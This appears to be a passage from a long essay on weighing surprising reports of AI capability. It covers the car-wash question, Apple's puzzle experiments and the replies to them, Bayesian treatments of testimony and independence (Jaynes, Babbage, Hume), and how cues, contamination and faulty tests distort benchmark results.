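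A record of similar systems can also support the inference. If researchers had tested hundreds of models and found that none that failed the easy task passed the hard one, a report of an exception would deserve suspicion, even if nobody knew why the tasks were linked. No such evidence connects the car-wash question to proving theorems. No step of a typical proof depends on where a car is, and people who cite the mistake rarely offer statistics.

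### The car-wash question

The enthusiast's argument failed here because other people reproduced the mistake. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that when the question spread online, some users took the answers as proof that AI is not intelligent. Others blamed the people asking, and one called the question a "stupid and unclear example". Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, suggested that the failing models were typically small or had "thinking" switched off.

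Felix Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that gives customers access to many models through one service. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes giving each model the text "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", followed by "Should I walk or drive?" The model had to choose one of the two and give a reason. On a single attempt, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. He then asked each model ten more times:

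| Correct answers in ten attempts | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (2.0 Flash Lite, 3 Flash and 3 Pro) |
| 7 or 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and every Claude model except Opus 4.6 |

A polling company gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving. The question may therefore be less clear than it looks, or some people may have clicked without thinking. But 46 of the 53 models did worse than the people, so a confusing prompt is not enough to explain the result.

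Hay's explanation fits the results better, but only partly. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so some models may have done little or no reasoning. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, was right only twice.

Opper sells tools for giving models more context, and Wunderlich recommends more context as a remedy, so the company had an interest in the result. But independent tests found the same mistake. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six wordings of the question, measuring whether each model gave a higher probability to "walk" or "drive". Six of the models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six versions. Hiding or contradicting the distance shifted every model towards "drive", which suggests that the short distance largely caused the mistake.

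The original question is now a poor test, because it has circulated so widely that newer models may have learned the answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 new questions with similar traps, such as plans to carry water in a slotted spoon or to fuel an electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models tested, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of the questions. Opus 4.6, which had answered Wunderlich's question correctly every time, scored 44.5%.

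These percentages show that the failure was not limited to one question, but they do not measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately selected questions that a strong model had got wrong. The models often knew the relevant fact. When the researchers removed the distracting task and asked only about that fact, many models that had failed answered correctly.

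*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a similar problem in professional work. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of 30 engineering problems that had no valid answer. It noted the difficulty in another 8, but in 5 of these it still gave figures for a state that could not exist, such as the forces left in a structure by a load that would have made it collapse. An engineer who assumed that a model good at hard calculations would also check whether they made sense could easily miss these failures.

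### What a success refutes and a failure leaves open

The statement that a system cannot do something covers every attempt under the stated conditions, so a single success refutes it. A single failure shows only that one attempt failed. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

P(n failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 25% of the time will fail every attempt in about one out of 18 series of ten. Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence against a 25% success rate. A hundred failures in a row would make even a 3% rate doubtful.

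The success has to be well controlled, however. On Wunderlich's single attempt, Perplexity's model Sonar chose driving, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. It then chose walking ten times out of ten. A model that picks between two answers will often be right by luck, so one correct choice shows little. A correct list of 255 puzzle moves is much better evidence, provided that nobody supplied the answer.

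One success also refutes only the claim that a system cannot do a task, and does not establish a capability. One failure refutes the claim that a system always succeeds.

Repeating an attempt does not help if every repetition has the same flaw. Before using failures to support "cannot", a tester should vary at least these conditions:

- The wording. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times and got no correct answers. When Jo told the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, it was right 85% of the time. More instructions are not always better, though. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 attempts with those instructions alone, but in at most 30% when they were part of a longer prompt from a real product.
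- The number of attempts. GLM-4.7 was wrong on Wunderlich's single attempt but right in six of the next ten.
- The time and length allowed. A model may do badly because its settings limit its reasoning or leave too little room for the answer.
- The tools. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 solved at most 3 in 100 of the longer problems without tools. In a test with tools, 44 of 50 attempts succeeded.
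- The model version. GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly seven times out of ten, while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. A failure by one version is weak evidence about the next, and a newer version may even do worse.

No set of tests can cover every condition, but if a model fails many times under all these variations, a user can reasonably expect it to keep failing under ordinary conditions.

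### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published one of the best-known reports of failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and a program checked every move:

- Tower of Hanoi, with a growing number of disks.
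- Checker Jumping, in which the player makes red and blue checkers on a line change places by sliding them or jumping over one of the other colour.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of Claude and DeepSeek's model did about as well as the reasoning versions, or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for both. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves.

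Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, despite having plenty of room left. Giving the models the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. The paper concludes that such models lack general reasoning abilities beyond a certain level of complexity. Some readers went further and took the results as proof that the models do not reason at all.

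With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve it went wrong before move 50. The shortest solutions to both puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves. A model can therefore get steps right in one task and still get the same steps wrong in a longer one.

### The objections and Apple's reply

Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by the model Claude Opus. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules. Apple's program had scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure, including any correct answer that the puzzle was impossible.

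In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that a larger boat would change the structure of the puzzle, which understates the problem, since the puzzles they removed had no solution. They defended the rest of the experiment better, noting that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves.

Lawsen also objected that the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. Apple removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, because that solution needs only about 2,600 tokens.

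Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models had chosen to stop early. He quoted output in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. Stopping early may explain some failures, but it can't explain an illegal move written before the model stopped, and Apple found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk attempt came at about move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a further test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models in which no output was cut off.

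Lawsen then asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's conclusion, but the program still works, so the failures at listing moves are no reason to reject a report that a model solved a 15-disk puzzle by writing code.

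### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the full solution would not be an obstacle. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they did worse and often moved the disks back and forth without making progress.

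The results were different for River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple, because one pair can ferry the others across a pair at a time, in 197 crossings. With the smaller boat, far fewer moves are allowed. The number of people is therefore a poor guide to the puzzle's difficulty, and the failure with three pairs was specific to particular models.

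*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of which was Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy again fell abruptly as the puzzles grew. Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall is a sign of shallow pattern matching.

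Their own formula for Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its chance of solving the puzzle with n disks is

P(success) ≈ p^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p = 0.999, its chance of solving the puzzle without an error is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and less than 2% for twelve, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that used the right method throughout but slipped about once in a thousand moves would therefore also seem to collapse.

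But a constant rate of slips does not fit Apple's results. If the models made about one error every 40 moves, as they seemed to with eight disks, they would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Errors must have become more frequent as the puzzle grew.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for this. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. In their account, small errors in attention build up over a long task, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

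a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. The model can therefore fail suddenly without switching from reasoning to something else. The full formula closely matched many of the results from about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of task, but it failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.

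Apple's central observation still stands after these tests. The reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable when they had to write out long Tower of Hanoi solutions without tools, and neither output limits nor impossible puzzles explain this. The failures on River Crossing with six or more pairs should be discounted because those puzzles had no solution. The sudden collapse also does not show a basic inability to reason, since accumulated errors could produce the same pattern.

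The result also cannot rule out success by a larger system built around a model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that used language models to complete a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. Someone who dismissed this report because of Apple's paper would have confused a model working alone with a system designed to overcome the model's errors.

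### Criticisms that outlive their models

In 2022 Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University, warned his colleagues about "underclaiming", or understating what language systems can do. One form was citing an old system's failure as if it applied to current ones. For example, some papers still cited a 2017 study of how easily irrelevant sentences misled reading-comprehension programs, without mentioning that much better programs had since replaced the ones it tested. Bowman feared that such claims would damage researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for further progress.

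The habit continued in July 2026, when Wu and colleagues wrote that mainstream models "(e.g., Gemini and DeepSeek)" tend to recommend walking to the car wash. The only Gemini model in their main results was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already replaced. Months earlier, Wunderlich had found that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro answered a nearly identical question correctly every time. The statement was true of some Gemini models, but a reader would take it to describe the current ones.

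Apple's results soon received similar treatment. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* stated that "state-of-the-art LLMs" could handle five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. It cited Apple's June paper, which predated GPT-5 and other newer models. The claim was not quite right even for the older models, since DeepSeek-R1 had solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. The tests by Utsho and colleagues suggest that newer models still fail on larger puzzles, but Apple's paper could not have shown that.

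## Weighing a report against the chance of error or fraud

If no law or theorem rules out a report, a doubter can still say that a mistake is more likely than the thing reported. A reader can test that claim by comparing estimates of the two probabilities, even rough ones.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

E. T. Jaynes analysed Soal's telepathy tests with Gloria Stewart in a textbook chapter called *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). Soal reported that she named 9,410 cards correctly out of 37,100. With five symbols to choose from, chance predicts 7,420 hits. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually strays from that figure, is

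√(37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 77

Mrs Stewart scored 1,990 more hits than expected by chance, an excess of about 25.8 standard deviations. An excess of five or more standard deviations occurs by chance only about once in 3.5 million attempts. Her hit rate was only 25.4%, or roughly one extra hit in every 19 cards, but luck cannot explain that rate over so many cards.

In *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of the chapter, Jaynes compares pure guessing with the hypothesis that she was telepathic enough to be right 25.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio between them is

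e^(n × [f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))]) ≈ 10¹³⁶

where n is the number of cards, f is her hit rate and p is the rate that chance predicts. (Jaynes warns against using the familiar bell curve this far from the average. It would exaggerate the ratio more than a hundred million times.) Jaynes put his own prior odds for ESP at about 1 to 10 billion. If guessing and telepathy were the only possibilities, the report should have made even him practically certain that she was telepathic.

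Jaynes did not believe that Mrs Stewart was telepathic, because there were other possible explanations, all of them ordinary. Someone might have made mistakes in the records. Mrs Stewart might have tricked the experimenters for fun, using a small mirror that nobody noticed. The experimenters might have left out her bad days or invented the whole thing. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the accidental ones, and assumes that any of them could have produced 9,410 hits about as easily as real telepathy could.

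### Adding the other explanations

Bayes' theorem can handle any number of explanations:

P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H) / [P(D|H₁)P(H₁) + P(D|H₂)P(H₂) + … + P(D|Hₖ)P(Hₖ)]

In Bayes' theorem, D is the report and H is one of the explanations H₁ to Hₖ. P(H) is the prior probability of H, P(D|H) is the probability of getting the report if H is true, and P(H|D) is the probability of H after the report. The denominator is the sum of P(D|Hᵢ)P(Hᵢ) over all the explanations, which must not overlap and must together cover every possibility.

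Suppose a reader shares Jaynes's prior for telepathy and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a report like Soal's comes from deception. Only the relative sizes of the figures in the third column matter.

| Explanation | Prior | Relative probability of the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 99.9% | 10⁻¹³⁶ | practically zero |
| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
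| Deception | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99.99999% |

The report all but rules out chance, and the probability that chance loses goes to telepathy and deception, making each about a thousand times as likely. But deception is still ten million times as likely as telepathy, as it was before the report. Another 37,100 cards with the same hit rate would make chance even less credible without changing that ratio. Soal's side could persuade this reader only by making deception less likely, for example by letting a hostile observer keep the records.

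The data in this example made telepathy more probable, though they reduced the reader's confidence in the experimenters. Jaynes therefore goes too far when he writes that sensational data have the opposite effect on belief from the one intended. A report makes a claim less probable only if people would be more likely to issue the report when the claim is false than when it is true.

Jaynes had himself made a true report that others disbelieved. He and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method for finding the frequencies in a signal that separated them orders of magnitude more finely than the usual method. He thought other researchers would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once, but they found it easier to believe that he and Bretthorst were charlatans than to believe the actual claim. The two won the doubters over by giving away their programs, so that anyone could try the method on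 their own data. Jaynes still thought people could disbelieve a true report and be reasoning properly.

### How the same report can divide two honest readers

Jaynes argued that two reasonable readers can see the same evidence without coming closer to agreement. A reader learns from a report that somebody has claimed something, and readers can differ about how much to trust that person's claims.

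Suppose two readers both give a claim about a new AI model a prior of 1%. Both think its developer would be 90% likely to announce the result if it were true. The first trusts the developer and thinks the same announcement would be 0.9% likely if the claim were false. The second thinks the developer announces nearly everything and puts that chance at 45%. The likelihood ratio is 100 for the first reader and 2 for the second. After the announcement, the first thinks the claim is about 50% likely to be true, and the second about 2%. They now disagree sharply, even though they started with the same prior and neither made a mistake in reasoning.

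Jaynes went further and wrote that hearing a claim makes a listener believe it less if the listener already thought deception more likely than the claim. The blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) quotes the passage. A commenter there objected that even a dishonest opponent is usually a little more likely to assert something if it is true, so hearing the assertion should make the listener slightly more confident in it. The objection is correct. The second reader in the example thought a false announcement far more likely than a true one, but still moved from 1% to 2%.

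The two readers disagree about how much to trust the developer's announcements, so more announcements from the same developer will not settle the matter. They would do better to look for independent evidence or check whether the developer's earlier claims proved true.

### A worked example with an AI test

Suppose a testing organisation wants to know whether a model can reliably complete software projects that take a skilled person a week. Before testing, the organisation thinks there is a 1% chance that it can. The test detects the capability in 90% of models that have it and gives a false positive for 5% of models that don't.

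Among 10,000 models like this one, 100 would have the capability, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 would pass as well. A model that passes is therefore one of 585, of which 90 have the capability:

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

A passing result is good evidence, since it makes the capability about 15 times as likely as before, but the capability was so unlikely to begin with that the result is still probably a false positive.

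Suppose a second organisation tests the model and the model passes again. If the second test has the same two rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, the likelihood ratio of 18 applies twice. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 3.3:1, a probability of 77%.

The second test might instead share an error with the first. If both organisations used the same faulty scoring program, for example, any model that wrongly passed the first test would also wrongly pass the second. The second pass would then barely change the probability that the model has the capability. It would fall from 15% to 14%, because a model with the capability would fail the second test 10% of the time, whereas a model that passed the first because of the error would always pass again.

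These results depend heavily on the prior:

| Prior | After one pass | After two independent passes | After two passes with a shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 14% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 64% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 94% |

A reader who starts at 50% hardly needs the second test. For a reader who starts at 1%, the decision depends on whether the tests are independent. For a reader who starts at 0.1%, two independent passes raise the probability to 24%. That reader should still be doubtful, but 24% is much too high to call the report impossible.

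### Babbage's witnesses

The point about independence comes from an old argument over miracles. Hume held that testimony could establish a miracle only if the testimony's being false would be more improbable than the miracle. In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, a chapter from the 1830s, Babbage accepted this condition but argued that witnesses could meet it. He put numbers on the two improbabilities, which Hume had not done.

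He imagined witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and have no connection with one another. Two of them will both be wrong about one time in 10,000, and six will all be wrong about one time in a trillion. Babbage estimated from past experience of death that the odds against a dead man's returning to life were 200 billion to 1. Six such witnesses agreeing in a falsehood would therefore be five times as improbable as the miracle. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the result is

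(99/1)⁶ / 200,000,000,000 ≈ 4.7

or a probability of about 82%. Babbage concluded that as long as independent witnesses tell the truth more often than not, enough of them can establish any miracle that isn't strictly impossible.

The philosopher John Earman revived the argument in his book *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) and showed that each witness need only be more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it did not. Suppose each would report it 80% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. One witness's report would be very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4/3, but a hundred independent witnesses who all reported the miracle would multiply its odds by about three trillion.

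The mathematics is sound, but Earman's critics asked whether anyone ever has a hundred independent witnesses, and Earman himself agreed that independence is hard to establish. *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018), a blog post that explains the dispute without equations, quotes the Hume scholar Peter Millican's complaint that Earman mostly ignores how one could know that witnesses are independent. The post gives the example of St Paul's statement that 500 people saw the risen Jesus, which is a single report whose weight depends on Paul's reliability. Similarly, fifty news stories about a company's announcement usually count as one report.

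### The miracle on the stage

Arif Ahmed objected in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) that even witnesses who have never had contact with one another may lack the independence that Babbage's calculation requires.

Ahmed imagines a stage surrounded by sealed cells, each holding one sensible, honest witness who cannot communicate with the others. A self-proclaimed prophet has predicted a miracle, and each witness writes down what happens. Every report describes a man walking across a tank of water with nothing to hold him up.

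The witnesses have not influenced one another. But suppose the investigator knows that the walk was a conjuring trick. She learns from the first few reports that the trick is a good one, so she becomes more confident that the next witness will have been fooled too. Babbage's calculation requires that, once she knows there was no miracle, one false report should not change how likely she thinks the next one is. This condition fails because all the witnesses are looking at the same trick.

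For an investigator who doesn't know what happened, each report raises the probabilities of a miracle and a good trick together, and lowers the probability of explanations such as a single witness's mistake. If she thought a trick more likely at the start, she should still think so after a thousand reports. The same reasoning applies to Mrs Stewart's cards, with telepathy as the miracle and deception as the trick.

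This is a better defence of Hume than denying that witnesses can ever be reliable, but it applies only to evidence that is all of one kind. A witness who was under the tank and saw no support, or one who had helped build the stage, could provide evidence against a trick beyond what the audience saw. Ahmed thinks his argument explains why different kinds of evidence are worth more than many copies of one kind. So he has not shown that testimony could never establish a miracle.

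Tests of AI systems can share part of their error in the same way. Suppose the prior is again 1%, and 1 percentage point of the 5% false-positive rate comes from a flaw common to both tests, such as answers that leaked into the model's training data. The rest comes from unrelated mistakes. Two passes then give a probability of 41%, compared with 77% for fully independent tests. A third pass on a test with the same flaw raises it only to 42%, while a third pass on a test without that flaw, with the usual rates of 90% and 5%, raises it to 93%. The probability cannot go much above 50%, however many tests with the flaw the model passes.

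### When the proof of impossibility may be wrong

A critic may answer that none of this matters if there is a proof that the reported event cannot happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should still not put the probability at zero. They were writing about catastrophes, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the earth. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe, they point out, has really calculated its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

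P(X) = P(X|A sound)P(A sound) + P(X|A unsound)P(A unsound)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. For this reader, the overall chance of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

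A proof of impossibility is the special case in which the first term is zero. For the earlier example, in which the argument is 99% likely to be sound and X has a 10% chance if it is not, the formula gives

P(X) = 0 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

One pass on the AI test described above would raise this probability to about 2%, and three independent passes would raise it to 85%. Since X can happen only if the proof fails, the three passes would also raise the chance that the proof is unsound from 1% to about 86%. A reader who sees three passes should look for the mistake in the proof.

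According to Ord and colleagues, an argument is sound only if its background theory is adequate, the model built from that theory fits the case, and the calculations are right. Suppose a critic cites a theorem about transformers to argue that a reported result is impossible. The theorem and the calculations are each 99.9% likely to be correct, but there is a 5% chance that the theorem does not describe the system in the report. The argument is then about 95% likely to be sound, and almost all the doubt comes from whether the theorem applies. If the reported result has a 10% chance of being real when the argument is unsound, its overall probability is about one in 200.

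Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000 and estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range understates the share of flawed papers, since many are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Jaynes supposed that hundreds of experiments were reported every month and that about one a decade turned out to be wrong. That error rate is close to the raw retraction rate and is probably far too low.

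The chance that an argument is wrong matters most when the argument gives a very small probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No one can be that sure of an argument, so a careful listener should not adopt that figure. The listener could still think the collider perfectly safe, for other reasons as well.

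A second proof of impossibility helps if it is independent of the first. If each proof is 99% likely to be sound and the two share no assumptions, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, and the probability of X is about one in 100,000. Two proofs that rely on the same doubtful description of the system both fail if that description is wrong, as two tests would if they used the same faulty scoring program.

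A reader can use the formula and still dismiss some impossible-sounding claims. The example's generous 10% suits a report that would be fairly ordinary if the proof did not exist. For a claim that would be extremely unlikely even without the proof, the reader might use one in a million instead, which gives a total of one in 100 million.

### How the numbers can mislead

A reader who dislikes a report can always choose a prior low enough to reject it. Jaynes calls a prior of zero for ESP too dogmatic, but a prior of one in a trillion, chosen after reading the report, would have much the same effect. He recommends imagining a result that would leave you completely undecided, a method he credits to the statistician I. J. Good. Suppose someone claims to be able to read sealed digits from 0 to 9, and you could somehow be sure that luck was the only alternative. If three correct digits in a row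 would leave you undecided, your prior odds are about 1 to 1,000. If it would take ten, they are 1 to 10 billion. The exercise is most useful before reading the report, when the reader doesn't yet know which answer would be convenient.

Leaving out an explanation does more damage than giving it a bad prior, because it has the same effect as calling the explanation impossible. Jaynes's first calculation made telepathy almost certain, but adding deception as a possible explanation reversed the conclusion with the same data. Nobody can list every way a test might go wrong, but a reader can include an entry for faults nobody has thought of. In 2011, a physicist judging the report of faster-than-light neutrinos could have given a high probability to "some fault in the timing" without guessing that it was a badly connected fibre. But an unspecified fault can explain away any result, so its probability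 should fall as people look for faults and fail to find them.

The answer of 15% in the AI example is falsely precise because it assumes that the prior is exactly 1% and the false-positive rate exactly 5%. If the prior could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and the false-positive rate anywhere from 2% to 10%, the answer could be anywhere from 4% to 48%, and a reader who reports only the 15% hides that uncertainty.

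*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It responds to people who would avoid numbers altogether by arguing that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert opinion. When people cannot avoid a choice, they have nothing better to work with, and the same is true of someone deciding what to do about a report. The range from 4% to 48% is wide, but no figure in it justifies accepting the claim outright or calling it impossible.

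*Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* defends Hume by arguing that his account of evidence was never mathematical and that Earman misrepresented it by forcing it into Bayes' theorem. That may be right about Hume, but it doesn't help anyone who has to judge two tests. A reader who avoids the calculation still has to decide whether the second test adds anything.

### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

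The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and sceptics often quote it against surprising reports. People disagree about whether it adds anything to Bayes' theorem.

On the simplest reading, the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that a claim with a low prior needs a high likelihood ratio to become probable. If the prior is 1%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 99 to bring them level, and if the prior odds are 1 to 10 billion, it has to multiply them by 10 billion. Earman considers this a platitude. He points out that Hume's opponents accepted it too, and that the English writer Peter Annet had already said that an uncommon history needs more than common proof. Hume and his opponents disagreed about whether the evidence for particular miracles was strong enough, which the slogan cannot settle.

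The simple reading is also misleading unless "extraordinary" means more than "improbable". Richard Price, an eighteenth-century philosopher, gave the example of a lottery. Suppose a newspaper gets the winning number right nine times in ten, and it reports that ticket 79 has won out of a million. Ticket 79 had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but a reader should be 90% sure that the report is right. If the newspaper had made a mistake, it could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers, so it was very unlikely to print 79.

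Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones. A witness who names the colour correctly nine times in ten says the ball is white. The prior is one in 1,000, much higher than for the lottery ticket, but the probability that the witness is right is under 1% because every mistake about a black ball produces a false report of white.

A claim needs unusually strong evidence when its prior probability is low compared with the rate at which people would falsely report it. Any exact test score, such as 62.7%, is improbable in advance, but a competent tester's word is normally enough to establish it, because a mistake could have produced many other scores instead. A report that a model passed a test that no model should be able to pass needs stronger evidence, because leaked answers, a faulty scorer and fraud would all lead to the same report.

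Under Bayes' theorem, ordinary tests can add up to strong evidence. Three tests with a likelihood ratio of 18 each multiply the odds by more than 5,800 if their errors are independent. The theorem therefore doesn't support those who take the slogan to require an extraordinary kind of evidence and give ordinary tests no weight, however many there are. But Ahmed's argument gives their demand some justification in practice, because ordinary tests often share a source of error that repetition cannot remove. In that case, one test that rules out the shared error is worth more than many that do not. It can still be an ordinary test, such as a set of new questions that the model's developer has never seen.

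## How false reports arise and which checks expose them

A reader who suspects that a surprising report has an ordinary explanation can often test for it, but the test must fit the explanation. For example, new questions can show whether a model had memorised the old ones, but not whether a person is secretly helping it.

### Unintended cues

In 1904 people in Berlin were talking about a horse called Clever Hans, who answered questions about arithmetic, reading and music by tapping his hoof. He answered several people besides his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, so a secret arrangement between the two was an unlikely explanation.

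*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that solved the puzzle. Hans got 90% to 100% of questions right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst then fitted Hans with blinders and noted whether the horse could see the questioner as it tapped. This was sometimes hard to judge, because Hans strained to see the questioner.

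| Could Hans see the questioner? | Correct with large blinders | Correct with small blinders |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6% of 35 tests | 24% of 25 tests |
| Undecided | 18% of 11 tests | 72% of 39 tests |
| Yes | 89% of 56 tests | 82% of 44 tests |

With the large blinders, Hans failed when he could not see the questioner. With the small ones, which von Osten had fitted himself, Hans may have peered over the edge in many tests. Von Osten counted these doubtful tests as ones in which Hans could not see, which would mean Hans was right in 34 of 64 tests (53%) without seeing the questioner. A Berlin newspaper reported that he still answered correctly with blinders on.

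The cue was a slight movement of the questioner's head. People leaned forward a little after asking a question, and jerked their heads up when Hans reached the right number of taps, without knowing they did either. Once Pfungst had learned the movements, he could make Hans give any answer, or keep still and make him fail.

Von Osten thought instead that Hans could hear him silently saying the question to himself. Hans got 95% of 20 tests wrong when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, and all 28 right when he let it through. But when Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans was sometimes right even with the sound blocked. Von Osten had known which result his theory predicted in each test, and Pfungst attributed von Osten's success to autosuggestion.

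Someone testing a chatbot can give similar cues. If she asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and moves on after every right one, the chatbot can improve its score by changing its answer whenever she asks. To prevent this, she could write all her messages in advance, or have someone who doesn't know the answers hold the conversation.

### Contamination and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. For each problem, a model must fix a bug, and the fix counts as correct if the program then passes certain tests. Because the projects are public, a model's training data may include the original fixes.

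On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the set and said that the set was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The company found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a detail that the problem never mentions, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind, in 2026 and again found faults that caused correct answers to be rejected.

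The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. Even if every other test was sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were faulty. A good programmer who had never seen the set could fail many of these, whereas a model that remembered the original repair would know the unstated details and pass.

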